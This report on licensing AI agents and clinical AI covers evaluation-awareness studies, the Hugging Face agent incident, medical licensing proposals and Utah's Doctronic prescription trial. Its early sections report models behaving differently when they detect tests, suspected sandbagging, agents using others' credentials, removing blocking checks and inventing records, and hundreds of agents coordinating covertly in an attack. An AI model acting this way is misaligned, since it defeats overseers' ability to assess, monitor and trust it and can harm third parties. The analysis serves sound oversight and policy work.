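*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in a safety test and in similar situations from real use. The test checked whether an agent respected a warning it came across during a long task. The real cases came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. All six models did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan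 cuándo los evalúan* (2026). In 57.0 to 83.7 percent of test runs, depending on the model, the models wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested, compared with 4.6 to 23.5 percent of real cases.

The models' behaviour seems to have depended on what they thought the test was for. They succeeded 61.3 percent of the time when they correctly guessed that they were supposed to respect warnings, but only 22.8 percent of the time when they thought the aim was to resist planted instructions, perhaps because they took a genuine warning for an attacker's trick. In a follow-up experiment by Hsu and Arnesen, telling the models that they were being tested made no significant difference, but telling them the right purpose improved their results substantially, and telling them the wrong one made the results worse. The study covered only six models, and the test cases only roughly matched the real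 ones.

In another experiment, a model behaved better when it was told about the test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice gave Anthropic's models a task designed to tempt them into a forbidden shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the instructions began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 barely changed, from 57 to 53 percent. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. The added line also hinted at the purpose of the test, so the result may fit what Hsu and Arnesen found. Either way, an assessor who saw only the 7 percent figure could license an agent that takes the shortcut about five times as often when it isn't told about the test.

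The problem is likely to grow. OpenAI reported more signs of test recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra than in its predecessor, and Zvi Mowshowitz suspects, because its scores were uneven, that the model also held back on some tests of dangerous capabilities. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reports on AISI's tests of new models before release and finds that many of the properties that help people catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. AISI also found that models sometimes change their behaviour depending on whether someone is monitoring them, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

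A model may recognize a test without saying so, so an assessor can't rely on whether the model mentions one. In an earlier study, AISI found that a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, but both could tell tests from real use when the researchers asked them.

More realistic tests help for a while. OpenAI says that newer models are better at detecting inconsistent tool responses, invented data and obstacles that look deliberate, so they may recognize tests that older models did not. Models can detect even OpenAI's replays of real work if a simulated tool returns something odd. OpenAI also uses "auditor agents", which have a large computing budget and keep changing the task in response to what the model does. They have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and inventing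 records to replace lost ones without telling the user. A licensing body could run its own auditor agents, which would be harder for a developer to prepare for than a fixed exam.

Assessors can also compare an agent's test results with its record in real work. Models that did better in Hsu and Arnesen's test tended to do better in real use, so the test was still useful for ranking them. But a ranking isn't enough for a licence with a pass mark, which depends on how often the agent will fail. If the agent's failure rate in the supervised period differs greatly from its rate in the exam, the licensing body should find out why before it lets the agent act alone.

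### Agents in groups

Businesses often run many agents at once, and a group may do things that its members would not do alone. The clearest warning is the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. OpenAI let two people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, work at its offices for a total of six days to investigate. They describe their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

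OpenAI had set up about 1,200 agents to work separately, but they began to communicate through an unauthorised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later took part in the attack, which lasted several days. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release. Even so, an exam that tested agents one at a time could not have shown what hundreds of them would do once they could communicate.

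After the incident, OpenAI extended its monitoring and began to examine its agents' written reasoning much more closely, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's safety tests now also cover whether an agent carries out unauthorised requests from other agents. Homeland Security News Wire recommends running stand-down drills on whole teams of agents, since stopping one agent achieves little if another has already taken over its work.

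Feng and colleagues expect certificates to help developers combine agents from different companies. A group of only level 1 agents would get nothing done because each would wait for instructions, while a group of level 5 agents might communicate so little that people would struggle to steer or audit it. But each certificate would describe an agent tested with its own user. If the user is another agent, the approvals the certificate relies on come from software, which an attacker might also deceive.

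Assessors could test agents in the numbers and combinations a business plans to use, and have one agent relay a forbidden request to the others. They can't test every combination, so the certificate could limit how many copies may run together and which other agents they may contact. The deployer could enforce those limits by blocking all other connections.

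## Licensing AI as a clinician: the proposals in medicine

Fisher and colleagues' idea of basing an agent's test on the human licence is most developed in medicine. American doctors pass national exams, work for years under supervision and hold a state licence, so anyone designing a licence for AI has a complete process to adapt. Nobody has yet put such a design into practice. In June 2026, neither the federal regulator nor any state licensing board allowed a fully autonomous AI to practise medicine, according to a Washington Post report excerpted in beSpacific's *Inside the Trump-backed push to bring AI doctors into American medicine* (2026).

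### Why device approval suits narrow tools

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, treats clinical AI as "software as a medical device". It has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools on that basis, mostly for narrow tasks, as Bressman, Shachar and colleagues (2025) note in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*. A program that picks out high-risk lesions on lung scans fits the clearance process well. It takes one kind of image and gives one of a few answers, which testers can compare with known diagnoses, and a single manufacturer is responsible for it.

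One general language model might interpret a lab result, suggest an antibiotic dose and answer a patient's message. One company may build the model, another adapt it for medicine and a third supply add-ons, which leaves nobody clearly accountable, according to Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health economics institute. The model's answers vary, and its developers keep changing it. In a passage quoted by Digital Health Insights, the FDA now accepts that methods designed for software with "bounded inputs and fixed outputs" may not suit generative AI.

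Medical licensing boards face a similar problem with human doctors. They cannot test a doctor on every patient she will see, so they test her general knowledge, require supervised training and can revoke her licence. Bressman and colleagues compare today's worries about AI, such as invented facts and declining performance, with late nineteenth-century worries about quack remedies and badly trained doctors.

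### An exam and a residency for software

Bressman and colleagues would license AI much as states license doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. An AI system would first take "AI national board examinations", which would test competencies defined in advance. If it passed, it would move to a supervised pilot at an accredited "implementation center", a health system with expertise in AI. They call this stage a residency, after the supervised hospital training that new doctors complete.

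The licence would then set the system's scope of practice, meaning the work it may do, for which patients and with how much autonomy. It would also specify how closely a clinician should supervise each function. For example, a system might read adults' chest X-rays on its own but need a clinician to confirm everything it reports about a child.

A licensed system would still need each hospital's permission to work there. Hospitals already "credential" their doctors, which means they decide which procedures each licensed doctor may perform on site. Under the proposal, a hospital's AI governance committee would do the same for software. It would check how the system would work at that hospital, grant privileges within the licensed scope and monitor the results. If quality fell below a set threshold, the committee could withdraw one privilege or switch the system off. For example, a hospital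 that found the system took poor histories from Spanish-speaking patients could stop it from taking those histories without waiting for a national authority.

Every year the system would retake an updated test for each competency, and the licensing board would review measures of its clinical performance. The board would also need to know about any updates to the system between tests. It could respond to complaints by putting the system on probation, requiring a software fix or extra safeguards, or suspending or revoking the licence. A public database would list disciplined models and the plans for correcting them.

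Bressman and colleagues would prefer a new federal board to run all this, but they also describe a version that relies on existing bodies. The FDA would assess systems before release, so developers wouldn't have to apply to 50 states. State medical boards would handle discipline under common standards.

In the journal's accompanying editorial, *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) call the proposal a "clever thought experiment" and agree that generative models can make mistakes much as people do, through gaps in knowledge or lapses in judgement. They think existing rules can handle many single-purpose tools, but that a central regulator would still have to examine a model's particular dangers before anyone used it. They leave open who would be liable for errors, and whether anyone could build a body with enough expertise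 to do for AI what medical boards do for clinicians.

### One agent in a rural clinic

*A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel, 2026), published in *JAMA*, goes further and covers agents that make care decisions without a clinician reviewing each case. The main reason for using such agents is a shortage of doctors. Bergman told Penn LDI that AI assistants can help existing clinicians see more patients, but the number of clinicians still limits the gain, and the extra patients can worsen burnout. He thinks only agents that handle some care with little or no supervision can expand capacity.

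His example is a rural health centre that has lost most or all of its doctors. Suppose a company wants its agent to provide primary care there. The agent first takes all three parts of the US Medical Licensing Examination, the national exam for doctors, and any relevant specialty exams. It has to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on each of the three parts. This is stricter than the rule for people, many of whom become doctors after scoring below the median. But language models are especially good at answering written questions, so the exam would probably stop few of the leading ones.

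The agent then works in the clinic under supervision. It has to perform adequately on a set number of patients, with human clinicians reviewing the cases. Even if the reviewers found no dangerous errors in 600 cases, the true rate could still be as high as one in 200 by the rule of three, or 50 such errors in 10,000 visits. Supervision is also difficult in a clinic that has lost its doctors, because few people there can review the agent's work. Doctors elsewhere could do it online, but they would see the agent's record of the visit and might never meet the patient.

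If the agent passes, it gets a licence for a defined scope in that clinic. It might take histories and recommend next steps, but a clinician would have to prescribe any drugs it recommended, such as antibiotics. A patient who would otherwise have waited weeks or driven for hours could have an online visit instead, and someone with a cold might get all the advice she needs during that visit. The agent would hand a patient with chest pain to a human at once, so the clinic would always need somebody ready to take over.

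The licence would last one or two years, with monitoring throughout. The clinic's duties would include checking the agent's results on its own patients and reporting harm.

Bergman wants Congress to create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight, funded by developers' fees, within the Department of Health and Human Services. The office would set its benchmarks with help from specialty boards and the organisations that accredit hospitals and doctors' training. Developers could consult it before applying.

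### Do exam scores predict care?

In medicine, improvements in things that are easy to measure have often failed to make patients healthier. *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* describes a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, where an AI system helped staff document diagnoses and treatment plans. The documentation improved, but treatment failed just as often. An exam is even further from real care because its questions set out the relevant facts, whereas a patient may forget a symptom or not realise that it matters.

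Both proposals partly address this by using the exam only to decide which systems may enter the supervised period. However, a reviewer reading the agent's notes would judge its diagnoses and treatment plans on paper, and better notes did not improve patients' outcomes in the Kenyan trial. The clinic would also have to find out what happened to patients afterwards, such as whether those the agent sent home ended up in an emergency department.

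The FDA is considering a similar combination of tests. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on a "competency-based approach", in which a developer would test a device against benchmarks and then confirm its performance in clinical settings. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) reports that a device could be compared with either the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or the performance of a median clinician. These standards could differ greatly, because a panel can catch mistakes that a typical doctor makes alone. A patient in Bergman's clinic might care more about how the agent compares with waiting weeks to see anyone. Britain faced a similar choice of standard for self-driving cars.

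The FDA also asks in its paper whether it should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. This would get agents to underserved clinics sooner, but the first patients would bear more of the risk. The paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, is only a request for comments. It changes no policy and takes no position on whether the agency would need new legal powers. The law firm Covington warns in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that formal policy on generative AI could take years, since the agency's main guidance on AI devices came several years after its first discussion paper on them in 2019.

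### Licensing the model or its use in a clinic

Bergman criticizes a June 2026 White House order that set up voluntary reviews of powerful AI models, because a model can pass every exam and still do badly in a particular clinic. In his view, "clinical risk lives at the deployment layer". He draws a similar lesson from the Epic Sepsis Model, software that warns hospitals about sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The vendor's good results did not guarantee that the software would work well on another hospital's patients.

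Bergman proposes licensing the agent for one setting, while Bressman and colleagues rely more on hospital credentialing. The FDA also wants manufacturers to evaluate the finished device, not just the general model inside it, according to Covington. But a manufacturer may not know when another company has changed that model. The FDA asks whether contracts or technical controls could help, and suggests that model developers could voluntarily file information with the agency for device makers to cite.

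If each clinic needs a full supervised period, agents will spread slowly, and small clinics are less able than university hospitals to run a governance committee. But if one trial counts everywhere, relying on it could repeat the mistake hospitals made when they trusted a vendor's results. A reasonable compromise would be full trials at several very different clinics, followed by a shorter check at each new one.

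Small clinics could start with the framework that the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest association of American doctors, published in October 2026. As Kallur explains in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, its questions cover what function the AI performs, what evidence shows that it can do so and what happens if it fails, what it may do and under whose oversight, and who is accountable. The framework isn't binding, and a clinic would still need someone able to judge the answers.

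### Should a doctor have to oversee the agent?

Bergman's proposal would allow some care without a doctor reviewing it. In June 2026 the AMA's delegates voted to campaign for laws requiring doctors to direct any autonomous AI used in treatment (Henry, 2026, *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*). They also asked the association to study licences for AI. The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, says that doctors must stay involved. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), he asks whether anyone with chest pain would really want a language model to treat them in the emergency room.

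Ezekiel Emanuel, one of Bergman's co-authors, argued almost the opposite in *JAMA* that August. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues, 2026) predicts that AI working alone will outperform doctors at tasks such as taking histories and making diagnoses. It argues that once AI does so consistently, adding a doctor to correct its errors will probably make care worse.

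The main evidence is a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. Combining people with AI improved results where people did better than the AI, but made them worse where the AI did better. In one study described in epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), GPT-4 alone scored a median of 92 percent for diagnostic reasoning while doctors using it scored 76 percent, which means the doctors rejected or failed to use some of its good reasoning.

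Much of the rest of the evidence compares AI with doctors in artificial conditions. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes a test on 56 difficult cases in which Microsoft's system reached the right diagnosis about four times as often as physicians, who had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. A 2023 randomised trial in real patients with type 2 diabetes gave one of the more convincing results. Patients who used a voice-based AI to adjust their insulin reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. But adjusting insulin is a narrow, repetitive task with a numerical target, so the trial is weak evidence of how AI would handle the mixed complaints that reach a rural clinic.

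The article acknowledges that most of its evidence comes from simulated cases, and it makes an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors. It dismisses a meta-analysis of 83 studies, which found no clear advantage for AI, because nearly all of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. But newer models have also replaced GPT-4, so the finding that doctors made GPT-4's results worse may not hold for today's systems. Two of its four authors have a financial interest in autonomous care. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI clinic company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI. The AMA also has an interest, since it represents the people whose work an agent would replace.

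The two sides also emphasise different human weaknesses. Emanuel and colleagues point to algorithm aversion, the tendency to override a computer even when told it is more accurate, which is strongest among experts. The legal scholar Nicholson Price worries about automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer too much. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) summarises his argument that rushed clinicians also have little time for careful oversight. Either weakness could spoil the supervised period in Bergman's design, because reviewers who override good decisions would make the agent look worse than it is, and reviewers who approve everything would hide its errors. A clinic could reduce both problems by having reviewers record their own decision before seeing the agent's.

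The meta-analysis supports deciding task by task whether a doctor must approve what the agent does, which a licence with a defined scope makes possible. The agent might adjust insulin alone once trials with real patients show that it does so better without a doctor, while a clinician keeps control of tasks where people still do better or nobody has made a fair comparison. Handing over a patient with chest pain to a doctor is different from having a doctor check every decision, so the finding that people worsen the results of an AI that outperforms them isn't an argument against such handovers. The AMA's October framework says that authority "should be earned through evidence", which leaves more room for this approach than the delegates' vote in June.

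### Fifty sets of rules or one licence

In mid-2026, American states were considering more than 250 bills on AI in health care, according to Penn LDI. Utah allows AI to renew some prescriptions, while California bans insurers from using AI to deny coverage. The Cicero Institute, a think tank, is promoting a model bill for states that want to license clinical AI themselves. A developer could therefore face a different test in every state, and patients' protection could depend on where they live.

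GRIP's *AI firms push national licensing system amid clinical liability questions*, citing Inside Health Policy, reports that AI health companies are lobbying federal officials for a single national licence because, they say, state-by-state approval slows innovation. A national licence would save the companies money, and patients could also benefit if the test was demanding. But if the test was weak and the licence overrode state law, states could not add their own protections. Bergman would accept federal rules that override state rules only if they come with "a real federal standard". Under his plan, states could not retest an agent's competence, but they would still make rules on scope, supervision, enforcement and insurance coverage.

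There is also a case for letting states go first, because nobody has tried either proposal and a mistake in one state's exam or supervised period would affect fewer people than the same mistake in a national licence. That case depends on states collecting and publishing comparable results. Bressman wants states to agree on common standards for their trials rather than let developers set the terms.

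Only Congress could give a national licence the power to override state law, and it has made little progress even on a much simpler bill. The *Healthy Technology Act of 2025*, introduced by the Arizona Republican David Schweikert on 7 January 2025, would let an AI system count as a "practitioner" that can prescribe drugs if state law authorises it and the FDA clears or approves it. The bill would rely on the FDA's existing device process, which Bressman and colleagues consider a poor fit for general models. It would not create the exams, supervised period or renewals in the two licensing proposals.

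The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on the day Schweikert introduced it and has stayed there since. LegisLetter's *H.R. 238* lists no cosponsors. In June 2026 Schweikert proposed a narrower measure, an *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-33*, which would allow AI to prescribe in military hospitals and under TRICARE, the military's health insurance programme, on similar conditions. Unless both houses pass the original bill before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse.

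## Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

In October 2025, without waiting for Congress, Utah signed an agreement that lets an AI system made by the company Doctronic renew patients' prescriptions, at first with a physician checking every renewal and later with much less supervision. Utah did not require the AI to pass an exam first, as both licensing proposals would, but the trial does include a supervised period and a limited scope.

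### How the sandbox works

Utah law normally lets only licensed professionals authorise a prescription. In 2024 the state legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, part of the Department of Commerce, to run a "regulatory sandbox", in which the state sets a rule aside for one company for a limited time to learn whether the rule should change. The head of the agency that regulates the industry must also sign each agreement, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. For medicine, that agency is the Division of Professional Licensing. An agreement lasts up to 12 months. The office may then extend it, and can end it at any time for any reason.

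The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms for Doctronic. The parties signed it on 23 and 24 October 2025, although its title calls it a draft. The licensing division promises not to penalise Doctronic for practising without a licence as long as the company keeps to the terms. It gives similar protection to physicians whose only role in a renewal is as the named prescriber, but patients keep their right to sue.

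In practice, the agreement works much like a licence for one company and one task, because without it the state could penalise the company for the same activity. The state says, however, that the agreement is neither a licence nor an endorsement.

### What the AI may renew

A patient proves her identity online and uploads a photograph of her pill bottle or its label. The AI reads the drug and dose, then checks them against Surescripts, a national record of dispensed prescriptions. It asks why she takes the drug and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. If her answers fit the clinical guidelines, it recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. If they don't, or if the information conflicts, it passes the case to a physician. The patient can ask for a physician at any point, and so can the pharmacist who receives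 the renewal. At launch each renewal cost $4, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*.

The AI can't start a new drug or change a dose. It can renew about 190 common medicines, including birth control, mostly for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) says the list excludes controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the list includes the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, even though the same memo proposes that patients who stay on them should have current laboratory results on file.

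### Three phases of review

The agreement reduces the physicians' part in three steps.

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, after it goes to the pharmacy |
| 3 | Everyone after that | A monthly sample of 5 to 10 percent |

At the start of phase 2, the physician's role changes from approver to observer on the scale of five autonomy levels. From then on, a patient may take the wrong drug before anyone notices the mistake.

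The agreement lists the measures Doctronic must report in each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the AI and how often pharmacists ask for a human. It doesn't set a pass mark for any of them, so it left officials to decide later what results would be good enough.

Under the amended terms, each group of medicines also advances separately, once Doctronic has filled 250 prescriptions in that group and the policy office has approved the move. The office says the trial was originally due to advance after 250 prescriptions in total. Becker's reported in January that physicians would check the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, but the signed agreement has no such rule.

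The amended rule is much stricter. Before the amendment, physicians might have checked barely more than one renewal per drug, because the 250 prescriptions were spread over 190 drugs. If the new groups match the classes in the agreement's drug list, which has at least nine, physicians will check at least 2,250 renewals before every group has moved on. But the office now counts prescriptions, whereas the agreement counted patients. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle says in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that many patients come back almost immediately to renew a second or third drug, so 250 prescriptions could come from far fewer than 250 people.

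### Has the AI acted alone?

Every detailed account up to October 2026 indicates that the AI had not started renewing prescriptions without physicians' checks. Becker's began its January report by saying that the AI renewed prescriptions "without physician involvement", but later described the physicians' checks. Semafor's *Utah becomes first US state to test AI prescriptions* (2026) correctly reported, a day after the announcement, that people would oversee the early renewals and autonomy would come later.

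About three months into the trial, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's public status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, confirmed that a licensed practitioner still had to authorise every request. Accounts published on 6 July still conflicted. Constantin (2026), in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*, described an AI that renewed prescriptions without a doctor, while ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that physicians were reviewing every prescription and that Doctronic expected to switch to fully automated renewals soon.

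The switch had not happened a month later, when Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that doctors were still "in the loop". In October, Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report, also described a physician approving each recommendation.

The original 12 months ended that month. In late November the policy office still listed Doctronic among its trials, but its published answers mentioned neither an extension nor a move to phase 2. A year after the signing, the company had not moved past the first phase, even though it wanted to move faster. Officials may have been cautious, or too few patients may have used the service.

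### The first five months

The state published results for the first five months in May. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. It passed the other 28 percent of cases to a physician, for instance because the patient needed new laboratory tests. Physicians thought 69 percent of these referrals were appropriate and 31 percent overcautious. For every 1,000 requests, that works out roughly as follows:

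| What the AI did | What physicians thought | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | First physician agreed | 655 |
| Recommended renewal | First physician wanted more information, second approved | 43 |
| Recommended renewal | Neither physician approved without more information | 22 |
| Referred the case | Referral appropriate | 193 |
| Referred the case | Referral overcautious | 87 |

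A physician who disagreed with a recommended renewal wanted more information first, such as a laboratory result, and didn't necessarily think the drug was unsafe. A second physician then reviewed the case and usually thought the extra information unnecessary. If approval by either physician counts as agreement, the agreement rate rises from 91 to 97 percent.

The 97 percent agreement rate is biased upward. The second physician reviewed only the cases where the first had objected, so this review could raise the rate but not lower it. A second review of the other 655 cases might have found objections too.

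The referrals that physicians called overcautious mainly took up patients' time. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the policy office welcomed overcaution in a new system and was in no hurry to reduce it. Doctronic's other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. But a system tuned to approve more might also miss more of the cases that need a doctor, so its record from before the change would be weaker evidence of its safety.

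### What agreement between doctor and AI leaves out

Doctronic's own physicians reviewed recommendations the AI had already made. Nobody compared their decisions with those of doctors who hadn't seen the AI's answer, so the results can't show how often the reviewers deferred to it. The state has begun an independent review.

The physicians also relied on the information the AI had gathered. In its May memo, the policy office lists what a Surescripts record may lack, including kidney tests, blood pressure readings and new diagnoses. If a hospital stopped a drug last week, the old prescription may still look active. If the patient doesn't mention the change, the AI and the physician can agree on the renewal and both be wrong.

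The results also don't show whether patients were better off. Three months in, the office had received no reports of serious safety incidents, and Doctronic had rated the risk in its disagreements with physicians as minor to moderate at worst. The office said it didn't yet have robust evidence of benefit because it planned to collect most measures of benefit in later phases. Even then, it will be hard to tell what the AI contributed without a similar group of patients who renew their prescriptions in the usual way. People who choose to use an AI service may be healthier, or more organised about their medicines, than those who don't.

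Deseret News (2026) reported Doctronic's claim that its system matches physicians' treatment plans 99 percent of the time. This figure, the company's best known, comes from its own study of 500 urgent-care consultations, not prescription renewals. In the same study, the AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81 percent of cases.

### What 250 renewals can show

If physicians check 250 renewals in one group of drugs and find no dangerous mistakes, the true rate of such mistakes could still be as high as 3 in 250, or 1.2 percent, by the rule of three. At that rate, 10,000 renewals would include 120 dangerous mistakes. If the next 1,000 renewals in the group were also clean, the highest plausible rate would fall to about 0.24 percent, but physicians would see those renewals only after the pharmacy had received them. In the final phase, reviewing a 10 percent sample of the 10,000 renewals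 would catch about 12 of the 120 mistakes.

The 250 cases may also be unevenly spread across the drugs in a group. Most of the renewals in the heart and blood pressure group might be for a few common pills, and those cases would reveal little about renewals of a riskier drug that only two patients took.

Whether an error rate of 1.2 percent is acceptable depends on how much harm a mistaken renewal could do. It might be acceptable for hay fever tablets, where the harm would probably be small, but not for blood thinners, which can cause serious bleeding. To show that the error rate is below one in 1,000, physicians would need to review about 3,000 cases without finding a mistake. Utah's amended rule lets safer groups move on sooner than riskier ones, but it still requires the same 250 prescriptions from each.

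### The licensing board asks for a halt

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, to suspend the trial immediately. They argued that a renewal is a clinical decision that requires checking for side effects and new drug interactions, and whether the medicine still works. Without these checks, a patient could stay on an outdated treatment for years. The American College of Physicians raised similar concerns about letting an AI approve renewals without a physician reviewing them at the time.

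The board also objected that it had learned of the agreement only once the system was live. The parties had signed it more than two months before the January announcement. Doctronic's proposal, which is part of the agreement, promised to share its results with the state medical board.

The policy office and the licensing division replied the next day and refused to suspend the trial. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a physician was still checking every renewal. The agencies reminded the board that its role was advisory and criticized it for acting outside a public meeting, but invited it to review the trial's data and comment on future proposals. Alan Smith, the family doctor who chairs the board, told ABC News that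 the message had been "no, you don't have a say in it".

The officials had a reasonable case against an immediate halt, since physicians could still stop a bad renewal before it reached the pharmacy. The board's stronger point was about who would decide when those checks could end. ABC News reported that five AI specialists oversaw the programme, none of them a doctor.

Two weeks later the policy office considered requiring Doctronic to obtain each patient's full medical record. It decided against a strict requirement, partly because an estimated 22 percent of Utah adults have no primary care provider and might lose access. It also pointed out that busy clinics often approve renewals with little review, and that Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill without asking the prescriber. The memo cites an estimate that missed medication causes 125,000 deaths a year in the United States.

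The office conceded that these comparisons were imperfect. A pharmacist may know the patient, and a full history matters most for people with long-term illnesses, as Doctronic's patients have. The office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free video consultation, and record patients' reasons if they refused.

The memo also suggests that the state might have caught some safety problems sooner if it had consulted the board earlier. Clinical experts had vetted the drug list before launch and removed several medicines, but members of the medical and pharmacy boards later raised concerns in public. The office then proposed removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and adding questions about bleeding before any renewal of a blood thinner. Flecainide has since come off the list, along with butalbital, a sedative used in some headache pills.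 The board has also set up a working group that meets regularly with the office.

### Outside critics and the FDA

In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, credits the trial with meaningful safeguards. But she found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability if a bad renewal injured someone, according to TechTarget. The policy office found a related problem in the company's terms of service, which stated that Doctronic "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed removing the disclaimer and lifting the limit for renewals. It now says companies in the sandbox may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm.

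Mello also warned of "scope creep", in which a company gets approval for a modest tool and then expands it with less scrutiny. Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that he wanted Doctronic to add injected drugs once the system had proved safe.

*AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (Bressman, 2026) criticises a pattern in which companies define their own benchmarks, persuade regulators to accept them, and study the results after launch. The policy office replies that companies may propose benchmarks but regulators must approve them. Bressman's description still fits the Doctronic agreement fairly well, because the company proposed the agreement's safety protocol and the benchmarks have no numbers.

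He also argues that the software meets the FDA's definition of a medical device. Utah and Doctronic say that prescribing is part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. The FDA declined to comment in January, telling Politico the matter was outside its remit, according to Becker's. By July it had signalled it did not plan to intervene, as reported in the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had asked the agency for permission.

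Utah can't waive federal law, so the FDA could still change its position. Until it does, patients depend mainly on the state's review, and the office responsible for that review must also encourage innovation.

### New companies and outside evaluators

Utah has since widened the sandbox. A second company, Legion Health, may renew prescriptions for mental health maintenance drugs, such as antidepressants, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. On 5 October 2026 the policy office announced three more trials (Holland & Knight, 2026, *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots*). In one, August AI will renew existing prescriptions for stable adults and screen these patients for suicidal thoughts. In another, Expect Fitness will draw up pelvic floor exercise plans from a questionnaire, and physical therapists will review the plans at first. The office also made agreements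 for future trials with two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*).

The third company, Nolla Health, goes furthest because its AI can prescribe a drug the patient has never taken. An adult with mild or moderate acne photographs their face, and the app scores the acne and chooses a cream or gel. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026), the app can choose from eight medicines, whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling.

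Nolla's agreement includes numbers that Doctronic's lacked. In the first phase, which covers 100 patients, two physicians must approve each prescription. For the next 400 patients, physicians review the prescriptions afterwards. After that, they check at least 10 percent of prescriptions each month. To advance to the next phase, the AI must agree with the physicians at least 95 percent of the time and never miss a "hard stop", a condition such as pregnancy that rules out a prescription.

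This is a clear improvement, but the result still depends on how cases are counted. Against the same 95 percent mark, Doctronic would have failed with its first-review figure of 91 percent and passed with the 97 percent that included second opinions. A perfect score on hard stops would also prove little if only a handful of the first 100 patients had one. The state could get stronger evidence by adding fictitious patients who should be refused.

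Nolla was also the first company to meet with the medical licensing board before approval, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews of Nolla's prescriptions. This gives the board a direct role in judging the AI's work, which it did not have in the Doctronic trial.

In June the policy office told Reason that it was exploring the use of third-party auditors, as reported in *Utah's AI Prescription Experiment Faces Resistance From the Medical Establishment* (2026), an article sympathetic to the trial. The October announcement brought in outside evaluators, including Mark Sendak of the company Vega Health, according to Stevens. Evaluators approved by the office will vet the clinical and technical aspects of new proposals. In the newer trials, where AI diagnoses and treats patients, auditing firms and academic health organisations will also examine anonymised records of the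 AI's decisions and try to break its safeguards.

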